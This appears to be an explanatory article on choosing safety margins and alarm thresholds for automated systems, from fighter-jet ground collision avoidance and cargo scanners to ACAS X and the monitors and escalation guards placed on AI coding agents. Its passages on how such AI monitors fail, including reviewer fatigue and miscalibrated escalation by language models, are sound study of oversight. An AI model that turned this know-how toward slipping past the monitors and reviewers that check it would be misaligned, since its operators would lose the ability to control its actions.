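# Costing safety margins for AI systems whose errors can harm their own operators

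## What a safety margin is and what it costs

A safety margin is the distance, time, probability or authority that a designer keeps in reserve so that an error does not cause harm. Some automated systems need one because they can hurt the people or organisations that run them. An autopilot can fail to pull up, an air-defence battery can fire on its own side, and a coding agent can delete its owner's database. The software may be a set of hand-written rules, a decision table that an optimiser computed in advance, or a model that learned from data. No margin eliminates the risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the aim of safety-critical design as safe outcomes "within a defined safety tolerance". Somebody has to choose that tolerance and pay for the margin needed to meet it.

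A fighter jet flying low over hills carries an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), a set of hand-written rules that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system takes the controls, rolls the wings level, pulls up and hands control back. Engineers use the term "runtime monitor" for a component that watches another system (here the pilot and aircraft) and can replace its action. When the jet dives towards a ridge, the monitor can take control now or wait half a second.

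The pilot may be about to pull out, in which case an automatic takeover would spoil the attack run. The pilot may also have blacked out under high acceleration. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) cites a figure of 28 seconds for the incapacitation that follows such a blackout, so a spoken warning would be useless. Waiting helps distinguish the two cases, because a conscious pilot may act in the meantime. But a jet descending at 100 metres a second loses 50 metres in half a second, after which a pull-up may no longer clear the ridge.

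A takeover like this is an intervention, which means any alert, block, takeover or shutdown that a safety function triggers. An intervention is a false alarm if no harm would have followed without it. If the monitor does not intervene and the jet hits the ridge, that is a missed action, or a miss. A nuisance intervention is one that the operator finds unwarranted or too early, even if the hazard was real. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and depends on it, including anyone aboard. Mission performance is how much of the intended work gets done, in whatever unit the operator values.

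False alarms and nuisance interventions overlap, but engineers can identify a nuisance by asking the operator, whereas a false alarm depends on what would have happened without the intervention, which nobody can observe once the system has acted. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho et al., 2015) describes test flights in which pilots flew towards terrain, started the recovery by hand at their own limit of comfort, and then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the point at which a takeover no longer seems too early and the last point at which the hardest possible pull-up still clears the ground. Aviation Today (2018) gave 1.5 seconds as the last point at which an alert pilot could still prevent the crash; if the pilot has done nothing by then, the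 system can treat the case as an emergency.

### Four outcomes and who pays for them

Crossing the two possible states of the world with the two possible actions gives four outcomes.

| | The system intervenes | The system does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm would follow** | Correct intervention: the operator keeps crew and aircraft and gives up that run | Missed action: the operator bears the crash, sometimes along with people on the ground |
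| **No harm would follow** | False alarm: the operator loses work and time, and some trust in the system | Correct silence: the work goes on, and the operator pays only for carrying the system |

The table assumes that interventions work and do no damage of their own. Neither is guaranteed. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap*, a study of light aircraft for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), separate "unresolved" risk, where the system tries to avoid the ground and fails, from "induced" risk, where a faulty activation creates a danger that did not exist. An error in the terrain database could cause the latter. They combine these in a risk ratio:

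risk ratio = (collisions outside the system's design limits + unresolved collisions + induced collisions) ÷ collisions expected without the system

The system makes flying safer if the ratio is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1. But the ratio counts only collisions, so a monitor that took the controls every few minutes could score very well while making the aircraft useless. LeClair and colleagues therefore set separate limits for nuisance activations.

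### When the operator is the one harmed

In many detection problems, the two kinds of error hurt different people. If an airport cargo scanner misses a bomb, passengers die; if it gives a false alarm, a shipper waits and the screening staff must open a parcel. A dispute about the scanner's settings is therefore partly a dispute between those groups. In the fighter, both errors hurt the operator, though only roughly, since the pilot risks death while the air force risks an aircraft and a mission. This ought to make the setting easier to agree on, because nobody gains much by shifting harm to somebody else.

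Operators can also turn a system off, as pilots can with Auto GCAS during operations (Lyons and colleagues). The problem predates automatic recovery. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learned to tune out ground-collision warnings or turn the systems off. Beyond some point, a wider margin produces more misses because operators turn the system off and it then catches nothing.

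Suppose, for example, that a cautious design would prevent 95% of imminent crashes while it is running, but pilots find it so irritating that they switch it off for 40% of their flying time. A less cautious design would prevent 80% and stays on throughout. If the danger is the same whether or not the system is running, the cautious design prevents 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of crashes, compared with 80% for the less cautious one.

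This explains why collision avoidance, the whole purpose of Auto GCAS, comes last among its design principles. Lyons and colleagues list them in order of priority as do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a plain-language guide from the FAA VAIL Project, which is building open-source versions, explains that in practice the software does nothing when it cannot establish that acting would help. Civil rules also treat unwanted alerts as a safety matter. An airworthiness rule from the FAA (2022) requires designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. They must also let the crew suppress the attention-getting part of an alert when a fault in the alerting function causes the alert and it interferes with safe flying.

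Operators can also use up the margin by taking more risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes Auto GCAS will always intervene may fly more aggressively. The pilot's head-up display shows two chevrons that move together as a takeover approaches. These let the pilot anticipate the takeover, but the pilot could also use them to judge how much lower it is possible to fly. Lyons and colleagues raise this as a possibility and do not claim to have seen it happen.

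### Four forms of margin

The most familiar form of safety margin is a buffer of distance or time. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy Architecture* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) describes a distance buffer in a rule-based system for light aircraft. The software predicts several escape paths and compares them with a terrain database. It intervenes when the last usable path would enter a protected layer above the ground, called the terrain clearance buffer. A thicker layer allows for larger errors in the map or the predicted path, but it also triggers takeovers on more flights that would not have crashed.

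The buffer is often better measured in time than in distance, because 100 metres is ample for a slow aircraft in level flight and almost nothing for a fast one in a dive. It can also vary with the situation. Garmin's *TA Alerting Conditions*, part of a manual for a rule-based traffic-alert system, describes a less sensitive setting at or below 2,000 feet above the terrain, where the aircraft is likely to be near an airport and nuisance alerts are more likely. At that setting, the system alerts when the closing speed of another aircraft leaves less than 20 seconds of separation. Higher up, the system is more sensitive.

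A probability threshold serves the same purpose when a system produces a score. A cargo scanner might sound an alarm whenever it estimates the chance of a bomb at more than 2%. That margin is wide because 2% is far below the 50% at which a bomb becomes more likely than not. If the scanner's scores are accurate, most parcels just above the threshold will be harmless.

A limit on authority restricts what the system may do unasked. LeClair and colleagues propose that Auto GCAS in a light aircraft should act only through a certified autopilot, which keeps to its normal rates of movement whatever command it receives. A wrong command then produces a moderate manoeuvre that the pilot can disconnect, whereas direct access to the control surfaces could produce a violent one. However, the system has to take over earlier, because a gentler pull-up must begin further from the ground. Certified autopilots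 generally stay below 2 g (twice the force of normal gravity), while the fighter system pulls 5 g. A tighter limit on authority therefore uses up some of the time buffer, and the nuisance rate tends to rise.

The last form is a fallback mode, a safer state that the system enters when something goes wrong. Carnegie Mellon University's chapter on safety uses safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a pressure tank. Thicker walls make a burst less likely, but if the tank does burst, it may do so at higher pressure and cause more harm. A relief valve keeps the pressure from getting that high, even in a tank with thinner walls. For Auto GCAS, LeClair and colleagues specify a standby mode in which the system stops protecting the aircraft if position, altitude or airspeed data become too inaccurate. This risks a missed action to avoid steering a healthy aircraft into a hill. The fallback is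 safe only if the pilot knows about it, so their design includes an alert when the protection is lost.

### Error rates, base rates and the ROC curve

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases in which the system intervenes. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases in which it does not. The base rate is the share of harmful cases among all those the system judges. Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, illustrates these rates with an imaginary cargo scanner that examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain a bomb. The scanner sounds an alarm for 90 of the bombs and for 500 of the 10,000 harmless items.

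- False-negative rate: 10 ÷ 100 = 10%
- False-positive rate: 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5%
- Base rate: 100 ÷ 10,100, or about 1%
- Share of alarms that are right: 90 ÷ 590, or about 15%

The developer looks at the error rates and sees a good scanner. The person opening parcels sees a scanner that is wrong more than five times out of six. Both are right, and the base rate accounts for the difference. In general, with base rate b,

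share of alarms that are right = (1 − FNR) × b ÷ [(1 − FNR) × b + FPR × (1 − b)]

where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. Keep the same scanner and let bombs appear in one item in 10,000, and only about one alarm in 560 is right. For half the alarms to be right at that base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%. Hazards that destroy aircraft or databases are rare in ordinary use, so this arithmetic matters for most of the systems at issue.

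A false-positive rate needs a countable number of harmless cases, such as parcels passing through a scanner, but a monitor that runs continuously has no natural unit to count. Cazares explains this with a bomb detector driving along a road, where the number of places it was correctly silent depends on whether the analyst divides the road into metres or centimetres. For such systems the usable figure is false alarms per hour or per kilometre. LeClair and colleagues state their proposed limits per flight hour, and such a figure is not directly comparable with a percentage.

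Lowering the alarm threshold catches more hazards but produces more false alarms. Plotting the share of hazards caught against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The curve runs from a system that never intervenes, which raises no false alarms but misses every hazard, to one that always intervenes. A detector that guesses at random produces a straight diagonal line between those ends, and a better detector's curve bends towards the corner where it would catch every hazard without a false alarm. The operating point is the threshold the designer picks, together with the two error rates it produces.

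Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve, where reducing one kind of error always increases the other. To reduce both, the designer needs a better curve, which requires better sensors, better predictions or a further check. In Cazares's example, a more expensive scanner re-examines only the items that set off the cheaper one. Together they catch 88 bombs instead of 90, and false alarms drop from 500 to 25. Whether the drop in false alarms justifies missing two more bombs depends on the losses from each kind of error. The curve doesn't include those losses or the base rate, so it can't identify the best operating point by itself. Decision theory supplies the formula for finding it.

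The half-second delay in the fighter only partly fits this picture. Like a stricter threshold, waiting reduces false alarms, and it also gives the monitor more information about the pilot. But it makes each correct intervention less likely to succeed. A curve based only on whether the system raised the alarm omits that loss, so for a recovery system the analyst has to count a takeover that comes too late as a miss.

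### What each kind of evidence can show

Decision theory shows how the best threshold changes with the costs and the base rate, but it doesn't supply those values. Researchers can simulate the same dive with and without an intervention and count false alarms and misses directly, though the counts depend on how realistic the simulated aircraft and pilot are. Hook and colleagues used simulated descents to test whether their system could save the aircraft, and recordings of real flights to test how often it would have interfered with ordinary flying.

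Experimenters can isolate how false alarms affect people's behaviour by varying the false-alarm rate while keeping the task the same, though laboratory volunteers rarely risk their lives. Service records show how people behave when the stakes are real, including whether they switch systems off, but seldom show what would have happened without the system. Testers of coding agents can run known harmful and harmless actions past the same safeguard and measure both error rates, but harmful actions may be more or less common in the test than in actual use. Accident reports give the most detail on how a margin failed. Because investigators write them only after something has gone wrong, the reports cannot be used to calculate how often the margin fails or to count the times it held.

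## Decision theory: how costs set a threshold

A monitor that estimates the chance of harm still needs a rule for turning the estimate into an action. The rule in decision theory is to choose the action with the lower expected cost, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability that harm will follow if the monitor does nothing, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

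- Intervening costs C_FA if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA.
- Doing nothing costs C_miss if the case is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_miss.

Intervening is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_FA + C_miss) > C_FA, and therefore

intervene when p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the monitor should intervene whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that the best action can therefore be one that suits the less likely possibility. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also shows that the decision depends on only one number, however many costs go into it. Doubling both costs does not change the threshold, so an air force can set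 it by deciding how many spoiled attack runs it would accept to avoid one crash, without knowing what a crash costs in dollars.

*PRISM* (2026) adapts the rule to AI assistants that offer help unasked. The assistant should offer help when the probability that the user will accept exceeds C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN). Here C_FA is the cost of making an offer that the user would reject (a false alarm), p_need is the probability that the user needs help, and C_FN is the cost of withholding help that the user needed and would have accepted. The threshold rises as the user becomes less likely to need help.

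### When every intervention has a cost

Even a correct intervention usually has a cost. An automatic pull-up spoils a jet's attack run whether or not the jet would have hit a ridge, and it sometimes comes too late to prevent the crash. Suppose every intervention costs k, the harm would cost L, and an intervention prevents the harm with probability e.

- Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L.
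- Intervening has an expected cost of k + p × (1 − e) × L.

The difference between the two is p × e × L − k, which is the average loss averted minus the price of averting it. So

intervene when p > k / (e × L)

Suppose a coding agent is about to run a command that might delete its owner's database. Pausing for approval costs the owner $5 worth of attention, losing the database would cost $50,000, and the reviewer stops a destructive command 80% of the time. Pausing is worthwhile when the probability of deletion is above a threshold of 5 / (0.8 × 50,000) = 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. If the reviewer stops only 10% of destructive commands, the threshold rises to 0.1%. A less reliable reviewer should therefore see fewer commands, because each $5 review prevents less expected loss. If the cost of intervening (k) is greater than the reviewer's effectiveness times the loss (e × L), intervening isn't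 worthwhile even when the harm is certain.

This is the earlier rule with the costs filled in. A false alarm costs k. A miss costs L, but a correct intervention would still have cost k + (1 − e) × L, so the miss is worse by e × L − k. Substituting k for C_FA and e × L − k for C_miss gives k / (e × L).

An easy mistake is to charge k for false alarms but nothing for correct interventions. If the intervention is fully effective, this gives a threshold of k / (k + L) instead of k / L. The error is tiny when the harm is thousands of times more costly than the intervention, but if a shutdown costs half as much as the harm it prevents, the threshold is 33% instead of 50%. Elkan found a similar inconsistency in the cost table of a published dataset on German bank loans. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted, although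 the bank's cash is the same in both cases. Elkan advises measuring every outcome from the same baseline, the operator's position before the decision.

Machine-learning researchers call a version of this formula Chow's rule, after Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that if a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c, the classifier should decline when its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. The chance of error is then at least c, which equals k / (e × L) when k = c and e = L = 1. Setting e to 1 assumes that whoever takes over the case never gets it wrong.

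*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents that can hand a decision to a person. If an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the agent should hand over any decision it is less than 75% likely to get right.

### The best point on the ROC curve

A designer with a ROC curve can find the same operating point without a probability for each case. Lower the alarm threshold slightly, so that the false-positive rate rises by ΔF and the share of hazards caught rises by ΔD. With base rate b, the extra false alarms add (1 − b) × ΔF × C_FA to the average cost of a case, and the extra detections remove b × ΔD × C_miss. Lowering the threshold pays until those amounts are equal, which happens where

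slope of the curve = ΔD / ΔF = (1 − b) × C_FA / (b × C_miss)

A typical ROC curve is steep near the corner where the system never intervenes and flat near the corner where it always does. Rare hazards and costly false alarms therefore call for a strict threshold, and costly misses call for a loose one. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) note that base rates and costs affect the best threshold only through the ratio of false-alarm cost to miss cost, with each cost weighted by how often that error could occur. If a rare hazard becomes ten times rarer and missing it becomes ten times more costly, the best operating point hardly moves.

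The base rate appears in the slope but not in the threshold for p, because p already takes it into account. A learned monitor's p can be too high if hazards were far more common in its training data than they are in use. Elkan gives a formula for correcting p, which assumes that the proportions of harmful and harmless cases have changed but that each kind of case looks the same as before. If half the training cases were harmful and the monitor gives a new case a 90% chance of harm, the corrected figure is about 0.09% in a setting where the hazard occurs once in 10,000 cases.

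### Rare hazards and tiered detection

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of those one-in-10,000 hazards and has a false-positive rate of 1%. A million cases contain 100 hazards, of which the monitor catches 99. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless cases. About 1% of its 10,098 alarms are true.

The odds of harm after such an alarm are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, so acting on it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 101 times as bad as a false alarm. A crash could easily be that much worse than a spoiled attack run. An alarm that is wrong 99% of the time can therefore be useful, provided the operator keeps obeying it.

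Cazares, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, recommended that managers who buy such detectors keep one that "cries wolf" and use it as the first tier of a larger system, like her pair of cargo scanners. The cheap scanner is far more informative when it stays silent than when it raises an alarm, since 9,500 of the 9,510 items it passes are harmless. Bombs make up 15% of the items that reach the expensive scanner, and the share of final alarms that are correct rises to 78%. In the 2017 journal version, Cazares assumed 20 false alarms from the second scanner instead of 25, which raises that share to 81%.

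We can use the cost rule to decide whether avoiding 475 false alarms, as in the original version, justifies missing two more bombs. The second tier lowers the total cost only if a missed bomb costs less than about 238 times as much as opening a parcel by hand. A bomb on an aircraft is surely worse than that, so on these figures the tiered system is worse than the single scanner if staff open every flagged parcel with equal care. But if staff who find a bomb in only 15% of the single scanner's alarms would wave through more than two of the 90 parcels with bombs, and would check the tiered system's rarer alarms properly, the tiered system misses fewer bombs overall.

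A further tier also needs information that the earlier one lacks. In the theoretical preprint *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) proves this for an extreme case. If a detector's input has lost the detail that distinguishes a group of safe tasks from a group of fatal ones, the detector lets through the same share of each group at any threshold. A second detector reading the same input would have the same problem.

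### When the backup can fail

False alarms in these examples have only created extra work, but they can also make an accident more likely. In *On Threshold Optimization in Fault Tolerant Systems*, Gustafsson, Åslund and colleagues analyse a system that switches to a backup whenever a fault detector raises an alarm. The navigation of the Swedish Gripen fighter works this way. A monitor compares the main inertial navigation system with a backup built on the steering system's sensors. Navigation can fail because the main system breaks down and the monitor misses it, or because the monitor raises an alarm and the backup then breaks down before anyone can make repairs.

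Let p1 be the probability that the main system fails, p2 the probability that the backup fails, P_FA the false-positive rate and P_D the share of faults that the monitor detects. If the backup's failures are independent of the main system's failures and of the alarms,

P(system failure) = p1 + (1 − p1) × p2 × P_FA − p1 × (1 − p2) × P_D

Without a monitor, the risk is p1. False alarms add to it because each one moves a healthy aircraft onto a backup that might fail. Correct detections reduce it. The best operating point is where the slope of the ROC curve equals (1 − p1) × p2 / [(1 − p2) × p1], which is close to p2 / p1 when both probabilities are small. The alarm threshold should therefore be stricter when the backup is less reliable.

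At its most sensitive setting the monitor always raises an alarm, so the aircraft always flies on the backup and the probability of failure is the backup's, p2. If the backup is ten times as likely to fail as the main system, that setting is ten times as dangerous as having no monitor.

Gustafsson and colleagues give a more complicated example with three sensors. The monitor watches a sensor that fails 20% of the time and, after an alarm, replaces its reading with an estimate based on another sensor. Their formulas give a system failure probability of 0.0004 if the monitor never raises an alarm and 0.0010 if it always does. The best threshold lowers the probability to about 0.0003, with a false-positive rate of 4% and a detection rate of 69%. The calculation doesn't include mission performance, so even an operator who cared only about safety would choose to leave almost a third of the faults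 undetected.

Even correct alarms can do harm. In another of their examples, a system whose first sensor has failed can continue with a second sensor or switch to a third. If the third is less reliable than the second, every alarm raises the risk, and the designer should leave the detector out.

The same reasoning applies to AI agents that can call a more capable "senior" model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) assumes that the senior model succeeds with probability q, that calling it costs γ, and that failing the task costs L. At its last step, the agent should call the senior model if its own chance of success is below q − γ/L. For example, if the senior model succeeds 95% of the time and calling it costs 1% of L, the agent should call it when its own chance of failure exceeds 6%. If the senior model always succeeded, this threshold would be 1%.

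### Setting a limit instead of a price

Many engineers prefer to fix a maximum probability of harm and get as much performance as they can within it, rather than assign a cost to failure. This limit is called a chance constraint. *Chance-Constrained Control for Safe Spacecraft Autonomy* (2024) writes it as P(safe) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is a risk bound that the user chooses, such as 0.01.

Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, applied a limit of this kind to a flying munition that searches an area and attacks whatever its sensor classifies as a target. A looser sensor threshold makes the munition more likely to recognise a real target it meets, but also more likely to attack a false one first. In one scenario, the threshold that maximises successful attacks gives a 0.535 probability of attacking the real target and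 a 0.318 probability of attacking a false one. Capping the probability of a false attack at 0.2 lowers the best achievable probability of success to 0.483.

The cap contains a hidden price, which a Lagrange multiplier brings out. Let V(t) be mission performance at threshold t, and H(t) the probability of harm. The task is to maximise V(t) while keeping H(t) at or below ε. Lagrange's method turns this into a problem without a limit by charging λ for each unit of harm above ε:

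maximise V(t) − λ × (H(t) − ε)

At the best threshold, a very small change in t makes no difference to this total, so the change in V equals λ times the change in H. Therefore λ = ΔV / ΔH, the performance the operator would gain for each unit by which the limit was relaxed. An operator who sets no limit but subtracts λ for each unit of harm maximises V(t) − λ × H(t). This differs from the total above only by λ × ε, which doesn't depend on t, so both operators choose the same threshold. If the best unrestricted threshold already satisfies the limit, λ is zero.

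The prices below follow from the formulas that Kish and colleagues give for their scenario.

| Limit on the probability of a false attack | Probability of a successful attack | Successful attacks given up per false attack avoided, at the margin |
|---|---|---|
| None (0.318 results) | 0.535 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.483 | about 1.0 |
| 0.1 | about 0.32 | about 2.4 |

A planner who sets the limit at 0.2 in effect treats one false attack as about as bad as one successful attack is good. At 0.1, a false attack counts as 2.4 times as bad. A planner who finds either weighting absurd has a reason to change the limit.

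Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove a general version of this for classifiers that may decline to answer. They consider one classifier that incurs a fixed penalty for declining and another that answers as many cases as it can while keeping its average loss on those answers below a target. Both should answer when the expected loss on a case is below some threshold and decline when it is above. If many cases fall exactly on the threshold, the second classifier may have to answer a random share of them.

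If the price of harm is fixed, the threshold for p stays the same and total harm rises or falls with the number of hazards. If total harm is limited instead, the implied price varies, and the designer also has to know how often each kind of case will occur to work out which threshold meets the limit.

Defenders of limits know about the equivalence, and some of their algorithms depend on it. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, by Ono, Pavone and colleagues, presents a method for planning the actions of space robots under a limit on the probability of failure. According to a Tech Briefs summary of work by Ono and Kuwata for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the method adds the limit to the cost function through a Lagrangian and then solves the problem by standard means. They object to penalties that a designer picks by hand, because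 such penalties are arbitrary and don't explicitly bound the probability of failure. The designer has to choose a number, run the optimiser and see how often the robot would fail.

Franc and colleagues give a more basic reason, that the two costs may be in different physical units. A commander may be unable to say how many spoiled attack runs equal one lost aircraft, but still be able to name a tolerable loss rate. *Position* (2025) extends the case against fixed penalties to neural network training, and recommends multipliers that adapt during training instead.

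*Learn then Bet* (2026) provides guarantees on error rates for monitors of AI agents. One of its example monitors flags a run that has reached 100 steps, or a step that repeats the previous action and uses more than 512 tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes). The guarantees cover false interventions and detection, but the effect of the intervention depends on the application, so an operator would still have to determine it.

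Choosing ε is no less arbitrary than choosing a penalty, but people can compare ε with the failure rate they observe or with risks they already accept. However, once a design meets the limit, the designer has no incentive to reduce the risk further, even where doing so would cost almost nothing. Calculating λ also reveals this problem.

### Where the theory breaks down

The formulas assume that p is accurate. A monitor is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often harm follows, so that harm follows in 2% of the cases it rates at 2%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias, and that the expected cost grows with the bias in either direction. A bias of one percentage point hardly matters when the threshold is 75%, but in the database example, where the threshold is 0.0125%, a monitor that underestimated every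 risk by that much would allow commands up to about eighty times as risky as the owner intended.

They also tested eight language models on decisions with recorded human outcomes, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model made a prediction, with a hint about its likely accuracy, and then chose whether to act or escalate. The estimated accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two others, which would tend to escalate even an answer that was certain to be correct. Without the hint, the models' choices implied that they overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

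Stating the costs in the prompt did not reliably fix the problem. When the researchers told one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that errors cost four times as much as escalating, its share of cost-minimising choices rose from 62% to 64%, and it reached 79% only with extended reasoning also switched on. Loans and hotel bookings are very different from deleted databases, and other models may do better, but an operator can't assume that a model's threshold reflects the operator's costs.

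*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using Chow's rule when confidence scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are in practice. One fix is to use the scores only to rank cases and find the best cut-off by experiment. Elkan suggests this for naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple family of statistical models whose probabilities tend to be too extreme even though their rankings tend to be right.

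The costs may be no better known than the probabilities, particularly when L depends on the monetary value someone places on a death. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on a guessed cost. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take and tested a guard that either allowed each one or escalated it to a person. Escalating a safe action had a cost of 1, allowing one that needed approval had a cost of 5, and allowing one that the guard should have blocked had a cost of 50. Escalating almost everything gave the lowest cost. Turan chose the 50 without measuring it, and acknowledges that a less extreme figure would change the result.

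The mix of actions matters just as much. Turan deliberately picked hard cases, and two-thirds of them needed approval or blocking. If only one action in 1,000 did, with the same split between approval and blocking, then under the costs Turan assigns, allowing everything would cost about 0.02 per action and escalating everything about 1. Allowing everything would therefore have the lower cost, whereas on the test set escalating everything does.

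Rare catastrophes make both problems worse, because the expected loss is a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous cost, and the operator knows neither well. Qian argues that past records give the wrong frequency for extreme events. Any fixed miss rate also makes the work unprofitable once L, the cost of a miss, is large enough. Suppose that each task earns 1, that one task in 10,000 is potentially fatal, and that the monitor misses 1% of those, or one per million tasks. If L is 100,000, the expected loss is 0.1 per task and the work is profitable. If L is ten million, the expected loss is 10 per task, ten times what the task earns.

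Qian proposes either reducing the miss rate in proportion as L grows or capping the loss itself, for instance with a spending ceiling. The cap looks more practical. By Qian's calculation, the number of labelled catastrophes needed to certify a low enough miss rate grows in proportion to L, and a well-run system stops producing them. Averages are also a poor guide for an operator who might not survive the first miss. An air force can lose a jet and carry on, but a company that loses its only database may never see the profits from later tasks, so it has a reason to intervene at a lower probability than the formula gives.

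Finally, the formulas treat e as a constant. If a person has to respond to the alarm, e depends on how many alarms that person has already had. Cazares cites a 1987 press report that someone on a US warship off Bahrain had turned off an audible radar alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him. The radar operator was looking away when the screen flashed a warning of an Iraqi jet, and the jet's attack killed 37 sailors.

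Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, extend the rule that meteorologists use for weather warnings by letting the share of people who comply depend on the false-alarm rate. The best warning threshold then depends on how people respond as well as on the ratio of costs. Turan similarly simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. Escalating everything lets through 57% of the dangerous actions, compared with 42% when the guard escalates only 64% of all actions. This result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to human data, and finding the real curve would take experiments on people.

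## Simulation: tuning aircraft alerts and robot failure detectors

The threshold rule compares intervening with doing nothing, as if a monitor had only one chance to decide. A collision-avoidance system decides again every second, so it can also wait and intervene later if the danger persists. To work out when waiting is best, the designer needs a model of how the danger is likely to develop, and usually has to simulate the finished system to find out how many alerts and collisions it produces.

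Large airliners worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a set of hand-written rules. When TCAS predicts that another aircraft will come too close within a set time, it issues an advisory to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) complained that no record remained of why some of these rules existed, and that correcting one part of the logic had unexpected effects on others. They proposed that engineers model how aircraft and pilots behave, assign penalties to alerts and collisions, and have a computer work out when to alert.

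The FAA adopted this approach for ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. The core of ACAS X is a decision table that an optimiser computes in advance. The system looks up the current situation in the table and does not learn in flight.

### How ACAS X prices an alert

The optimiser works on a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action taken and chance. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, describe one version from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. Five variables define a state:

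- the altitude difference between the two aircraft
- the vertical speed of the aircraft carrying the system
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the time left before a possible near-collision
- the advisory in force and how far the pilot has responded to it

Dividing each variable into steps gives about 15 million states. In each state, the system can issue no advisory or choose one of ten, although some are available only after others. The aircraft then accelerate partly at random. In the model, the pilot responds to a first advisory after five seconds, accelerating at 0.25 g, and to any later advisory sooner and with stronger acceleration.

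The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Asmar and Kochenderfer give it a cost of 1 and set every other cost relative to it. The last column below is the reciprocal of the cost.

| Event | Cost | Number that costs as much as one near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 | 1 |
| Starting an alert | 0.0025 | 400 |
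| Reversal (from climb to descend, or the opposite) | 0.008 | 125 |
| Strengthening (same direction, higher vertical speed) | 0.009 | about 111 |
| Weakening | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Telling the pilot to manoeuvre when the intruder is over 500 feet above or below | 0.01 | 100 |
| The same, when the intruder is over 1,000 feet above or below | 0.03 | about 33 |

A single advisory can incur several of these penalties. The last two discourage alerts when aircraft are passing at a normal vertical separation. The designers use some of the other penalties to enforce rules rather than to measure harm. For example, a forbidden change of advisory has a penalty of 1, the same as a near-collision, though nobody thinks it does that much harm.

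While running, the system adds a further cost of 0.05 to a reversal within ten seconds of the previous advisory, and 0.025 to a strengthening in that time. A quick reversal therefore has a total cost of at least 0.058 and a quick strengthening at least 0.034, although the table of costs ranks them the other way round. Asmar and Kochenderfer add these costs in flight because the costs depend on what the system did earlier, and recording that history in the state would make the optimiser's table much larger. The optimiser computes its table without them, so it underestimates future cost wherever a quick change of advisory is likely.

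### What waiting is worth

Dynamic programming finds the best action in every state by working backwards from the end of the encounter. Let J_k(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s with k steps left, C(s, a) the immediate cost of action a, and T(s, a, s′) the probability that this action leads to state s′. Then

J_k(s) = the minimum over actions a of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × J_(k−1)(s′)]

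where the sum runs over every possible next state. The optimiser starts with the last step, where there is no future to consider, and uses each answer to compute the one before it.

Suppose an intruder is 30 seconds from closest approach. Nine times out of ten, it levels off or turns away within ten seconds and the danger disappears. Otherwise it keeps coming, and the chance of a near-collision is 20% if the pilot does nothing. The chance at 30 seconds is therefore 2%. An alert at 30 seconds would prevent 99% of near-collisions, and an alert at 20 seconds would prevent 95%, because the pilot has less time to manoeuvre. The probabilities are invented, but the costs of 0.0025 for an alert and 1 for a near-collision are from the table.

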